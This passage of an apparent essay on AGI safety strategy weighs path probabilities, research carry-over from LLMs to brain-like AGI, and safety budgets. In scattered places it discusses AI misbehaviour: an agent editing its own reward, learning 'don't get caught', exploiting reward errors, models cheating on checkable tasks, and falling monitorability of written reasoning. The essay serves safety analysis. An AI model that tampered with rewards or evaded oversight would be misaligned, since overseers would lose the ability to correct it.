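0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%.

A research programme cuts the risk on each path by a tenth, to 9% and 27%. Someone who compares the paths one at a time will conclude that the programme must be good. But suppose it also produces ideas that make path B easier, and raises its probability to 40%. The total risk is now

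0.6 × 9% + 0.4 × 27% = 16.2%.

Overall risk has risen even though both paths have become safer. Path B is 20 percentage points riskier than A and is now 20 points more likely, which adds 4 points of risk, while the safety improvements remove only 1.8. The programme would have done more good than harm if it had raised B's probability to less than about 27.8%.

According to *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, Savage's theory gives the right answers if the acts can't influence which case holds. In this example, the programme can influence which AGI arrives first, but the difficulty of path B could be something it can't influence. Say there is a 60% chance that B is too hard to come first even with the programme's help, a 20% chance that it comes first only with that help, and a 20% chance that it comes first anyway. The programme reduces the risk from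 10% to 9% in the hardest case and from 30% to 27% in the easiest, but raises it from 10% to 27% in the middle case. The total risk is still 14% without the programme and 16.2% with it, but it's now obvious that running the programme doesn't dominate not running it.

Jeffrey proposed using the sure-thing principle only if the states are independent of the acts. Pearl thinks this rules out too many cases, and that only causal dependence makes the principle fail. His version requires the event to be equally probable whichever act the person performs.

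Laboratories probably hire more LLM safety researchers when LLMs are doing well, so a boom in LLM safety research is some evidence that AGI will come from LLMs. Jeffrey's restriction would rule out dominance arguments for that reason. Pearl's version allows them, as long as the research itself doesn't make AGI more likely to come from LLMs.

Pearl's condition also requires people to keep their categories fixed. He illustrates this with a joke, often credited to Will Rogers, that the people who moved from Oklahoma to California raised the average intelligence of both states. Reclassifying hybrid AGIs could have the same effect on estimates of risk. Suppose someone gives pure LLMs a 60% probability and a 5% risk, hybrids a 20% probability and a 20% risk, and purely brain-like systems a 20% probability and a 30% risk. If the hybrids count as prosaic, prosaic AGI has an average risk of 8.75%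 and brain-like AGI one of 30%. If they count as brain-like, the averages drop to 5% and 25%. Both paths then look safer, but the total risk is still 13%.

### Steering instead of covering every path

One reason for researchers to worry about changing the path to AGI is that the same work can make an AI both safer and more capable. For instance, training on human feedback can make a chatbot more obedient, and it also makes it a better product. Someone who works on the reward function of a brain-like AGI might learn something about how to get such a system to work at all.

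Byrnes generally doesn't like to discuss whether LLMs will scale to AGI, for what he calls "infohazard" reasons, meaning that the information itself could do harm if it spread. Presumably, people who learned exactly what LLMs lack would also learn what to build instead. The better his evidence for brain-like AGI is, the less he can use it to persuade people, so an argument that doesn't depend on how likely brain-like AGI is also suits him for this reason.

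Byrnes also wants to influence the order in which researchers discover things, so that protective technologies advance faster relative to dangerous ones. This is usually called differential technological development. He has made the case for it to Dileep George, a neuroscience and AI researcher who co-founded Numenta and Vicarious. George shares Byrnes's doubts about LLMs and his interest in the cortex's learning algorithm, and wants to work out how the algorithm works. Byrnes wishes George would first help find out how to give an AGI that uses it decent motivations, and would be happy for him to return to the cortex afterwards.

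According to Byrnes, the two projects involve different parts of the brain. The cortex learns, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain most of the machinery for innate drives such as hunger and the wish for company. He thinks reverse-engineering some of that machinery would help with safety, while working out the details of the cortex would basically not help at all. If he's right, two neuroscientists who both mean to prepare for brain-like AGI could have opposite effects on its risk.

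Steering toward one category of AGI over another is harder, because it requires knowing which is more dangerous. Byrnes finds it difficult to compare brain-like AGI with prosaic AGI, since he can vividly picture how the brain-like kind would come about but can't picture how the others would. He does think that a brain-like AGI would be worse if a blind search stumbled on its algorithm, as evolution did, than if people designed it.

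### Eth's three paths

In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Eth (2017) does rank whole categories of AGI by safety, and then considers which technologies would lead to the safest one. The paper predates today's LLMs and, unlike Byrnes, divides AGI into three paths. De novo AGI is software that people design from the ground up, often by extending machine learning, so it would include prosaic AGI. Neuromorphic AGI borrows key features of the brain and overlaps with what Byrnes calls brain-like AGI. Whole brain emulation would copy a particular person's brain.

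Eth agrees with the philosopher Nick Bostrom that neuromorphic AGI would be the most dangerous. It would be messier than a de novo design, so it would be harder to instill chosen values in it, and unlike an emulation, it wouldn't inherit a human's compassion. Safety would therefore fall as designs became more like the brain, then rise steeply as they approached full emulation.

Bostrom and Eth disagree about emulation. Bostrom worries that someone would still build the more powerful de novo AGI after emulations arrived, so humanity would have to survive two dangerous transitions instead of one. Eth replies that the transition to emulations would be fairly mild, because brains tolerate small errors, psychologists already know how to look for antisocial tendencies, and the billions of human-level minds on Earth have not taken over the world so far. Emulations of capable and ethical people could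 then work on the de novo transition at perhaps a thousand times human speed, a figure Eth takes from Hanson. Eth admits that market pressure might favor profitable emulations over ethical ones, and that a more competitive economy might neglect safety.

Even if emulation is the safest path, funding research towards it may be a mistake. Emulation and neuromorphic AGI both need a great deal of neuroscience, but neuromorphic AGI needs less of the fine detail and might arrive first, so funding emulation could bring about neuromorphic AGI, the worst outcome. Bostrom therefore suggested that even people who would rather have emulations might do better to promote de novo AGI.

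Eth proposes nanoscale probes as a technology that would help emulation more than neuromorphic AGI, a dangerous related technology. Much of the brain's computation happens inside cells and synapses, and Eth argues that only nanoscale probes could record it in a living brain. An emulation would probably need those recordings, while a neuromorphic AGI could rely on general principles and fill the gaps with other algorithms.

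The probes would also help neuromorphic AGI overtake de novo AGI, and Eth ranks neuromorphic AGI as the worse of the two. As an invented example, suppose the risk is 20% for de novo AGI, 30% for neuromorphic AGI and 5% for emulation, and the probes make de novo AGI less likely to come first. Shifting probability from de novo AGI to emulation lowers the risk in those cases by 15 percentage points, and shifting it to neuromorphic AGI raises the risk by 10. The probes then reduce the total risk if emulation gains more than 40% of the probability that de novo AGI loses. Eth sets a stricter condition, and supports speeding up emulation only if the chance of getting neuromorphic AGI first doesn't rise.

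Eth argues that the chance might even fall. Neuromorphic AGI and emulation rely on similar science, so they would probably arrive close together, and speeding one up by a few years could easily change their order. De novo AGI relies on different science and would probably arrive much earlier or much later than both, so the same speedup is less likely to change whether it comes before or after them.

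Since 2017, the de novo path has gained LLMs and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. If it now leads the other paths by decades, speeding them up by a few years won't change which comes first, so neural probes would do little good or harm as a way of steering between paths. If the lead is short, they could do a lot of either. Anyone deciding whether to fund probes for safety reasons therefore needs to know how large the lead is, which is a question about the paths' probabilities that Byrnes's "just in case" reasoning can't answer.

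### Does safety research really move the path?

One reply is that hardly any safety research affects which AGI comes first. Companies choose designs that work and that they can sell, and a few safety researchers won't change that. If this is right, the mayoral election example has little practical importance, and the simpler arithmetic is good enough.

This reply is incomplete because most individual pieces of safety research also have little effect on safety. In the earlier example of paths A and B, the total risk was 14%. If one researcher's whole career reduces the risk on each path by a ten-thousandth of its size, the total falls by 0.0014 percentage points. Turning an A world into a B world raises the risk by 20 percentage points, so the career does net harm if it has more than about a 1 in 14,000 chance of doing that, an influence nobody would notice. For the reply to succeed, the effect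 on the path must be small compared with the effect on safety, not just small in absolute terms.

Eth gives a reason to think it often will be. Many more people work on the risky technologies than on the safeguards, so one more person can make a proportionately bigger difference to the safeguards. This reasoning is most convincing for LLM safety. Thousands of engineers are already improving LLMs, and a paper on detecting deception in a chatbot probably won't bring AGI from LLMs noticeably closer.

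It is less comforting for brain-like AGI, because far fewer people work on that. In such a small field, one good idea about how the brain learns could make brain-like AGI arrive sooner. General research has a smaller version of this problem, because anything that speeds up all the paths equally doesn't change their order.

Byrnes's choice of topic partly answers this objection. He points out that high-functioning sociopaths can be very competent without caring about other people, so research on how the brain produces kindness could leave out most of what makes the brain intelligent. But he accepts that some drives, such as curiosity, are part of intelligence, and work on those would be harder to defend.

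Research on kindness could still speed up the arrival of brain-like AGI indirectly. If companies would refuse to run such an AGI until they trusted its motives, then a method that seemed to give it good ones would remove the last obstacle, whether or not the method worked. Byrnes doesn't expect companies to wait. He thinks an AGI that doesn't care about people could make its owners a lot of money for a while, as slaves who hated their masters did, and that somebody would run it. The less he expects companies to wait for good motives, the less reason he has to worry that his research will speed them up.

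## How much of today's safety research would carry over to a different kind of AGI?

Most AGI safety research today is about LLMs. If AGI turns out to be a different kind of system, only some of that work will still be useful. The share that carries over largely determines how much the probabilities of different paths to AGI matter.

Let *p* be the probability that AGI comes from LLMs, and count the value of LLM safety research as 1 if it does. Let *t* be the carry-over, the share of that value that survives if AGI arrives by another path. The expected value of the research is then

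*p* + (1 − *p*)*t*.

Suppose one person puts *p* at 0.3 and another puts it at 0.7. If *t* is 0.8, they value the research at 0.86 and 0.94, so they nearly agree. If *t* is 0.1, they value it at 0.37 and 0.73, so the second values it about twice as highly as the first. In general, a change in *p* changes the value by (1 − *t*) times as much.

A little carry-over can be enough to settle whether research is worth doing, but settling how it ranks against the alternatives takes a lot more. With a carry-over of 0.1, the path-specific programme from the earlier example would be worth its cost whatever the probabilities. But the two people would still disagree by a factor of two about its value, which matters if the programme competes with other research for the same staff.

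How much carries over matters more because current funding is so uneven. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety: 15. Conclusion*, revised in January 2026, Byrnes cites a tally of about $150 million a year for AGI safety worldwide. He says almost all of it goes to LLMs and governance, while technical alignment research unrelated to LLMs probably gets well under 1%, or less than $1.5 million. If a tenth of the value of the other work carried over, it would help the other paths as much as roughly $15 million of dedicated research, assuming a dollar buys equally good work in both fields. If only a thousandth carried over, the other paths would have almost no safety research to draw on.

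### Why Byrnes expects almost none

Byrnes sees hardly any overlap between making LLMs safe and making brain-like AGI safe. In *Foom & Doom 2*, his 2025 post on why alignment is hard, he describes brain-like AGI as a kind of actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has invented yet. He thinks its safety problems have more in common with those of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program from 2019, than with those of LLMs.

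Such an AI has a learned model of the world, a reward function, an actor that proposes actions, and a critic that estimates how much reward each action would bring. It can therefore choose between plans before trying any of them. The AI uses the actual reward to correct the critic only after it has acted, so it may plan with wrong estimates in a situation it hasn't met before. If the plan is to edit its own reward function, the correction comes too late to prevent the edit.

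Byrnes expects little overlap mainly because LLMs get most of their abilities from imitation. During pretraining, an LLM learns to output whatever a human writer would have written next, so it learns to act like the people it observes. It picks up kindness along with grammar because both are in the text. A human who sees Ahmed queue for ice cream learns that the queue leads to ice cream, but joins it only if they want some or care about fitting in. Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to treat what it learns about people purely as information about how to get what it wants.

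To show how much pretraining contributes, he makes up probabilities that an LLM will output a correct proof of a difficult theorem. They are 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on human or AI feedback, and 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Pretraining accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten by which the probability rises. This count favours pretraining, though, because the model probably needs most of those 47 just to write readable mathematics. A mathematician would care more about the rise from 0.1% to 30%.

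Training on human feedback also uses a reward function, usually another neural network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Byrnes doesn't think developers could reuse this method for brain-like AGI. In an LLM, the reward only has to favour some existing behaviours over others, and developers deliberately keep the model close to what pretraining produced. If they optimise much more strongly for reward, the model produces outputs that score well but make no sense. A brain-like AGI would have to learn all its behaviour from reward, so developers would need that stronger optimisation, and a capable planner could exploit the reward function's mistakes in much more dangerous ways. The reward would also be equally consistent with "don't get caught" and "don't do bad things", and Byrnes expects the AGI to learn the first.

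He also expects brain-like AGI to keep changing its own weights as it works things out. The AGI that developers tested on Monday might be somewhat different by Friday, and it might lose good intentions it started with. These changes also make it harder for a weaker, trusted AI to supervise a stronger one. If the stronger AI has spent six months planning a startup, the supervisor can't judge a single decision without learning much of what went into that decision. Checking 0.1% of the decisions could take nearly as much work as checking them all.

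### The case for more overlap

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, took nearly the opposite view in 2016. He wrote that even if AGI wasn't prosaic, aligning it would very likely resemble aligning prosaic AGI in important ways. It would probably use many of the same techniques, so researchers would have to deal with the problems those techniques caused in either case. He also thought the alignment proposals of the time depended only weakly on details such as a model's architecture.

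Christiano was writing before modern LLMs and expected a superhuman prosaic AGI to learn mainly by reinforcement, so the machine he had in mind was more like the one that worries Byrnes than today's chatbots are. His argument supports carry-over from one reinforcement learner to another well, but it supports carry-over from chatbots to brain-like AGI less strongly. In 2023, he claimed more broadly that the basic paradigm had not changed in any way relevant to alignment for more than ten years. *Foom & Doom 2* quotes this claim, and Byrnes is baffled that anyone could think MuZero and LLMs, which both appeared in those years, so similar.

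Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose views Byrnes had summarised in the post, agreed in a comment that MuZero and LLMs can be very different from an alignment perspective. But he said that interpretability, control and training on human feedback would transfer straightforwardly. (Control means preventing an AI from doing serious harm even if its motives are bad.) Greenblatt also thinks that if AI does become more like MuZero, the change will probably be gradual, with LLMs as components of the new systems.

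Hybrids of that kind could raise the carry-over a lot. Take the researcher from the earlier example who gives 30% to a larger LLM, 40% to an LLM with new components, 20% to a learner built on different principles and 10% to everything else. Suppose LLM safety research keeps 0.8 of its value for the hybrid and 0.1 for the last two. Its expected value is

0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.65.

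If the researcher swaps the probabilities of the hybrid and the new kind of learner, the value falls to 0.51, even though the probability of a pure LLM stays the same. So the value depends on how different the alternatives would be from LLMs, as well as how likely they are.

Recent history is a partial test of whether safety research survives a change of method. Before ChatGPT, safety researchers worried a lot about AIs that exploit mistakes in a reward function. For example, one program paused a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. The worry seemed outdated once people could ask a chatbot for help and get roughly what they meant. Then companies began training LLMs by reinforcement on tasks with checkable answers, and some models learned to cheat. This made the older research relevant again, though a few years earlier someone might reasonably have expected almost none of it to carry over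 to LLMs.

That episode also casts doubt on the formula's assumption that LLM safety research keeps its full value if AGI comes from LLMs. Byrnes thinks LLMs could reach AGI only by relying much more on reinforcement learning and by learning continually, which would remove his reasons for considering today's models fairly safe. If current research keeps a share *s* of its value for those future LLMs, its expected value is *ps* + (1 − *p*)*t*. With *s* at 0.5 and *t* at 0.1, the people who put *p* at 0.3 and 0.7 value the research at 0.22 and 0.38. The gap between them is smaller than before, but only because the research is now worth less if AGI comes from LLMs.

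### Moving the tools to another architecture

Nobody can test whether safety research carries over to a machine that doesn't exist, but researchers have tested whether it carries over between existing kinds of language model. Almost all LLMs are transformers, which can use each earlier word directly when they predict the next one. Recurrent models compress all the earlier text into a memory of fixed size. Two modern examples are RWKV and the state-space model Mamba.

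In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) studied whether three methods for examining or influencing the inside of a transformer also work on recurrent models. One experiment tested whether researchers can tell what a model knows when its answer is false. Paulo and colleagues trained Mamba and a transformer of similar size to answer correctly if a question mentioned Alice and wrongly if it mentioned Bob. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the correct answer from the model's internal activity on easy Alice questions, and tested them on hard Bob questions.

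On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes averaged 0.71 on Mamba and 0.67 on the transformer, across eleven tasks and several types of probe. On two of the arithmetic tasks, they averaged about 0.5 in both models. A separate detector, meant to distinguish hard Bob questions from hard Alice ones, did slightly worse on Mamba, scoring 0.76 to 0.82 depending on the type of probe, compared with 0.81 to 0.85 on the transformer.

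The second method, steering, pushes a model toward a behavior by adding a vector to its internal activity. In models of about 3 billion parameters, steering changed the probability of a behavior by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in the transformer. It had little effect on flattery or refusing requests in either model. The third method reads a provisional prediction from each layer of the model and worked much as it does in transformers.

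Dividing Mamba's steering result by the transformer's gives a crude carry-over of 0.75. For the probes, the figure is above 1. These ratios measure whether a technique still works, not its value for safety. A probe that scores 0.71 would misjudge many answers in either model. Still, the results are decent evidence that a change of architecture alone needn't make interpretability tools useless.

A tool can carry over even if the findings it produced don't. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge et al., 2024) compared Mamba with transformers using sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into separate features, each ideally corresponding to one concept. Most of the features were similar, and so were the circuits that continue a repeated pattern, for example by predicting "Potter" after "Harry" because the two words appeared together earlier. But Mamba writes information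 about each word into its memory one position late, so someone who assumed it worked exactly like a transformer might look for that information in the wrong place.

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, found a larger difference. Mamba has no attention heads, the components that many studies of transformers examine, so they first had to build an approximate substitute. They then disabled parts of Mamba and of a small transformer that seemed to be involved in recalling facts. On questions about capital cities, Mamba's perplexity (higher means worse predictions of the answer) rose from 40 to 231, while the transformer's fell from 121 to 79. Of the nine types of fact tested, Mamba got worse on all nine and the transformer on only two.

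Mohan and colleagues also used what they learned to improve the performance of seven state-space models by an average of 8.27%. That's a good result for the tools, but it shows that interpretability research can make an alternative to transformers more competitive.

The most striking claim of similarity has the weakest support. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, reported that 99.98% of 12,288 Mamba features had a strong match among the 32,768 features of a small transformer. They counted an overlap score above 0.35 as strong, on a scale from 0 to 1, and chose this threshold after seeing the scores. Even the best pair scored only 0.41. At that score, two features that each respond to 1,000 words have about 580 of those words in common.

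Two unrelated features that each responded to 52% of all words would score 0.35 by chance. Features from a good sparse autoencoder should respond to far fewer words, but Nagaraj and colleagues didn't compare their results with random pairs, which would have shown whether chance could explain them. They acknowledge this gap and leave the comparison to future work.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, still treats recurrent models as largely unexplored. Its open questions include how these models store and update information, and how to trace cause and effect from one memory state to the next.

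### Why success with Mamba proves little about brain-like AGI

These experiments vary the architecture, which Byrnes doesn't think matters much. Mamba and transformers store context differently, but both learn by predicting human text, and his argument is about AI that learns some other way. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he says he expects a paradigm shift much bigger than the one from recurrent networks to transformers. He could accept every result above and still think that almost none of today's safety research would carry over to brain-like AGI.

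The tools may also have worked because the models have so much in common. Paulo and colleagues note that the method for reading provisional predictions needs only one feature of the transformer, the way each layer adds a small update to a running total, and that modern recurrent models have this feature too. Nobody knows whether an undiscovered design would have it. The models tested had only 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and none was close to AGI.

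A more informative test would keep the architecture fixed and change how the model learns. Researchers could give one model more and more reinforcement learning and check whether probes that worked at the start still worked at the end. They could also try the same probes on a planning agent like MuZero. If the probes failed in either case, Greenblatt's view that interpretability transfers straightforwardly would look doubtful. If they worked in both, Byrnes would have to explain why brain-like AGI should be different. He might be able to, since he doesn't think it would be exactly like MuZero.

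For now, we should probably spread our belief over a wide range of values for *t*. As long as *t* doesn't depend on *p*, only the average of *t* matters in the formula, so someone who thinks 0.8 and 0.1 are equally likely can use 0.45. The research is then worth 0.615 if *p* is 0.3 and 0.835 if *p* is 0.7, so the probabilities still matter, but less than they would if *t* were known to be 0.1.

### Methods that depend on how a model writes

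Safety training can depend on a model's design in ways that aren't obvious until the design changes. Most LLMs write from left to right, and each word has to fit the words before it. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that safety training can therefore take a shortcut. The training teaches the model to begin its answer with a refusal, and the model then keeps refusing because it tends to stay consistent with what it has already written.

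Diffusion language models start with a blank or scrambled passage and fill it in over several steps, in an order that can vary, instead of having to write from left to right. If safety training has mostly taught a model how to begin an answer, there's no reason to expect it to work equally well on a model that may write the beginning last. *A2D* (2025) proposes a safety training method for diffusion models, meant to work for any order and number of steps. Developers can presumably change the training method but keep many of the training examples and the aim of refusing harmful requests. In that case, safety research carries over only partly, even between two kinds of model that both learn from human text.

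Monitoring of written reasoning depends even more on the AI's design. Many LLMs work through a problem in words before they answer, and a person or another AI can read those words for signs that something is wrong. This works only if the words are readable and reflect how the model reaches its answer. A brain-like AGI that planned using its learned model of the world might produce no written reasoning to monitor.

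Monitoring can become less useful even if the path to AGI stays the same. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra. For monitoring, *s* may therefore be well below 1 and *t* may be close to zero. Research on it is then most valuable to someone who expects AGI soon from models much like today's.

### Which kinds of work travel best?

Evaluations of what an AI can do should carry over fairly well. A test of whether an AI can build a company by itself works the same way whatever the AI's design. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that it will take only 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from the first impressive results of a new paradigm to superintelligence. If so, even evaluators with excellent tests might have only a few weeks to run them.

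A secure sandbox, where an AI can learn without access to the internet, would also be useful on several paths. Byrnes wants one for an "infant AGI" whose motives are still forming, and people working on control want one for their own reasons. In the conclusion of his series, Byrnes gives the project three stars out of five, partly because he doesn't know much about the subject.

Interpretability is harder to judge. Byrnes thinks an AGI's model of the world could grow to terabytes and include concepts that humans would need years to understand. He would like a huge public database of human-readable concepts, which researchers could match against patterns in the AGI's activity. Paulo and colleagues did something similar with probes, so their tools might help even if today's findings about transformers don't. But Byrnes guesses there is a 50% chance that AGI programmers either wouldn't use even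 an excellent database or would find it only marginally better than a mediocre one.

Research on reward design may carry over better from brain-like AGI to LLMs than the other way round. Byrnes says that the reward function is an especially important choice for any AGI that learns by reinforcement, and that the field has studied how to maximise rewards far more than what they should be. LLM developers already use reinforcement learning, and the more they use it, the more they will need the same research, so a researcher who doubts that brain-like AGI is coming could still support it. The part of this work that studies human social instincts would probably carry over less well, because LLMs already get much of their human-like behavior from text.

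Mathematical theory could carry over more than any other safety research. Byrnes gives five stars to proving anything rigorous about what the contents of a learned world model mean, because a proof could show what an AGI is trying to do. In principle, such a result might apply to any AI that learns a world model. But he also says the problem may be intractable, in which case there would be no result to carry over.

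Governance work varies more than any of these in how much would carry over. Many proposals rely on the fact that only a few companies can afford the data centres needed to train the best LLMs. Byrnes guesses that brain-like AGI could be trained and run with only about as much computing power as one gaming graphics card. Once the method was known, tens of thousands of people or groups around the world could use it. He thinks governments would then gain only a little from knowing where all the large data centres were. If his guess is wrong and the new paradigm also needs huge data centres, most of these proposals would carry over. Public education about AGI risk depends less on the hardware, and Byrnes considers it worthwhile for brain-like AGI too.

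Some safety work could even do harm if AGI doesn't come from LLMs. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes worries about campaigns to pause AI that mainly attack LLMs, because researchers trying to replace LLMs with something more powerful can present themselves as allies. He says nearly everyone he can think of who does this research already describes it in terms that sound like safety, such as "controllability" or "robustness". Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a campaign has a value of 1 if AGI comes from LLMs and −0.2 if it doesn't. If *p* is the probability that AGI comes from LLMs, the campaign's expected value is 0.64 when *p* is 0.7, 0.16 when *p* is 0.3, and negative when *p* is below 1/6.

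## Do the probabilities change how much research is warranted in total?

A budget for AGI safety research as a whole should depend on the total risk of catastrophe, whichever kind of AGI causes it. As in the earlier example of paths A and B, the total is the sum of each path's probability times its risk:

*r* = *p*₁*r*₁ + *p*₂*r*₂ + *p*₃*r*₃.

If every path is equally dangerous, the weights drop out. With a 10% risk on all three, the total is 10% for everybody. Suppose instead, with invented numbers, that the risk is 5% for prosaic AGI, 20% for brain-like AGI and 10% for anything else. For someone with weights of 70%, 20% and 10%, the total risk is

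0.7 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% + 0.1 × 10% = 8.5%.

For someone with weights of 20%, 70% and 10%, the overall risk is 16%. These two people agree about how dangerous each kind of AGI is, but one thinks the overall risk is almost twice as high as the other does.

Byrnes would be only slightly less worried if he believed that LLMs would lead to AGI, so the probabilities of the different paths may affect the total research he considers warranted less than they do in this example.

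### From a risk to a budget

Let *V* be the loss from a catastrophe and *x* the total spent on safety research before AGI arrives, both in billions of dollars. Assume that the research removes a share 1 − e^(−*kx*) of the risk. With *k* = 0.01, the first billion removes about 1% of the risk, the second removes about 1% of what is left, and so on. The cost of the research plus the expected loss that remains is

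*x* + *Vr*e^(−*kx*).

The best budget makes this sum as small as possible. At that point, one more dollar of research prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss, so *Vkr*e^(−*kx*) = 1. Solving for *x* gives

*x* = ln(*Vkr*)/*k*.

*Vkr* is the expected loss that the first dollar prevents. If it is 1 or less, no research pays for itself and the best budget is zero. This is the earlier break-even test applied to the total risk.

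The table gives the best budget for four sets of weights and two values of *V*. US regulators value a life at roughly $10 million. At $10 million a life, a loss of $100 trillion corresponds to ten million deaths and a loss of $1 trillion to 100,000.

| Weights (prosaic, brain-like, other) | Total risk | Best budget if *V* is $100 trillion | Best budget if *V* is $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 5% | $391 billion | $0 |
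| 70%, 20%, 10% | 8.5% | $444 billion | $0 |
| 20%, 70%, 10% | 16% | $508 billion | $47 billion |
| 0%, 100%, 0% | 20% | $530 billion | $69 billion |

With the larger loss, the budget stays between $391 billion and $530 billion whatever weights are used. The risk affects the budget only through its logarithm, so going from 8.5% to 16% adds $63 billion however large *V* is. Using the wrong weights is also fairly harmless. If the risk is really 16%, doing no research has an expected cost of $16 trillion, while spending $444 billion is about $25 billion worse than spending the best amount.

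With the smaller loss, research breaks even at a total risk of 10%, so whether any is warranted depends on the weights. At 8.5%, the first dollar prevents only 85 cents of loss. But making the right decision also gains less. Spending nothing when the risk is 16% forgoes a net benefit of $13 billion.

Byrnes remarks that many alignment researchers give the non-LLM scenario more than a 10% chance. Even if AGI from LLMs were perfectly safe, a 10% chance of brain-like AGI with a 20% risk of catastrophe would make the total risk 2%. In the first case, the first dollar of research would then prevent $20 of loss, and the best budget would be about $300 billion. In the second case, the first dollar would prevent only 20 cents of loss. So whether a 10% chance is enough to justify research depends on how bad someone thinks the catastrophe would be and how well they think research works.

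All of this assumes that the research works equally well on every path. If it is all LLM safety research and none of it carries over to other paths, it can remove only the risk from prosaic AGI, which is 0.7 × 5% = 3.5% for the first person and 0.2 × 5% = 1% for the second. With the larger loss, their best budgets are $356 billion and $230 billion. The second person is more worried about AGI overall but should spend less on this research, because most of the danger she expects comes from paths where it doesn't help.

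### Jones's estimate for the United States

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has tried to put realistic numbers into a model like this. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, a chapter of *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Jones (2025) concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is worthwhile in most of the scenarios he considers, even when he gives no weight to future generations. For the US, that is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed him for Stanford's business school.

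Jones notes that the US gave up about 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and that many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. He also calculates that if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person.

In the March 2025 working paper, Jones models a typical person who divides her income between consumption and safety, and who faces a single risk of extinction at the end of a period. Spending on safety lowers the risk along an exponential curve like the one above, except that some of the risk can't be removed at any price. In the baseline case, the risk is 1%, the period lasts ten years and half of the risk is removable. Spending a whole year's GDP on safety would remove half of the removable risk, lowering the total to 0.75%. The best policy in the model is to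 spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year.

Jones doesn't divide AI into paths, but varying the total risk in his model shows how different path probabilities could change the best level of spending. That level falls to 8.3% of GDP at a risk of 0.5% and to zero at 0.1%, and it rises to 23.2% at 2%.

Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran the model 10 million times with random ones, drawing the risk from between 0% and 2% and letting the other inputs vary widely. The best spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs. In another 33.1% it was zero, mostly because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. Fewer than 2% of the runs fell in between, so the best amount in this model is nearly always either zero or very large. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the share of runs where the best spending was zero fell to 12.8%.

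A government can't tell which run matches the real world, so it shouldn't spend nothing just because zero is the best amount in a third of them. For example, if the first dollar prevents no loss in a third of runs and $3 of loss in the rest, it prevents $2 of loss on average and is worth spending.

### Are those budgets too high?

The working paper's budgets seem to be based on comparing the benefit of ten years of research with the cost of only one year. Jones calculates that removing all of the removable risk would be worth 60% of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would cost 158% of one year's GDP and remove only two-thirds of that risk.

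A simpler check supports the same conclusion. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP, or about $85,000 per person, lowers everyone's risk of death by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 at $10 million a life. Jones's approximate test says spending is worthwhile if the effectiveness of a year's GDP (0.5), multiplied by the length of the period (10) and by the 60%, is above 1. The result is 3, but without the factor of ten it is 0.3, and the best budget is zero. The same factor affects the simulations, so the best budget would be zero in more than 33.1% of the runs if the full cost were included.

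With that correction, the probabilities assigned to each path could easily determine whether spending is worthwhile. Suppose prosaic AGI has a 1% risk and brain-like AGI a 10% risk, with everything else as in Jones's baseline. Someone who puts 90% on prosaic AGI and 10% on brain-like AGI gets a total risk of 1.9%, which is too low to make spending worthwhile. With 50% on each, the total risk is 5.5%, which is high enough.

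This doesn't show that the US should spend nothing. The baseline assumes that even a year's GDP would remove only a quarter of the risk, but the first few billion dollars might reduce the risk far more per dollar. Jones also gives a rougher calculation, in which 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current level. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compares the two in his slides, *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* He calculates that the rougher one implies spending about $1,000 per person, against nearly $14,000 in the baseline, and puts a double question mark over the smaller figure. For 340 million Americans, $1,000 each comes to $340 billion, or $34 billion a year for ten years.

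The rough version also changes how much the weights matter. If each 1% of extra spending always lowers the risk by the same small percentage, the best budget is almost exactly proportional to the risk. Raising the risk from 8.5% to 16% then nearly doubles the best budget, instead of adding $63 billion to several hundred billion. But under this assumption the first dollars are always worth spending, so the weights never affect whether to do any research. Nobody has the data to determine which curve is closer to the truth.

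Lashkari also doubts the estimates of risk. Jones cites a survey in which AI researchers' median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Lashkari lists several biases that could affect such estimates, including question framing, and quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, who thought many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective.

For people who dislike not knowing the probability, he suggests a rule like Γ-maximin, which means preparing for the worst probability in a plausible range. In the $100 trillion example, someone whose range runs from 8.5% to 16% would budget for 16% and spend $508 billion. But if it's also plausible that research doesn't work at all, the rule leads to spending nothing, because in the worst case the money is wasted.

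### A cheaper proposal

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue for a smaller and more definite programme. They list measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that they expect to cost the US government less than $400 billion over a decade, with at most $10 billion of that going to AI safety and governance.

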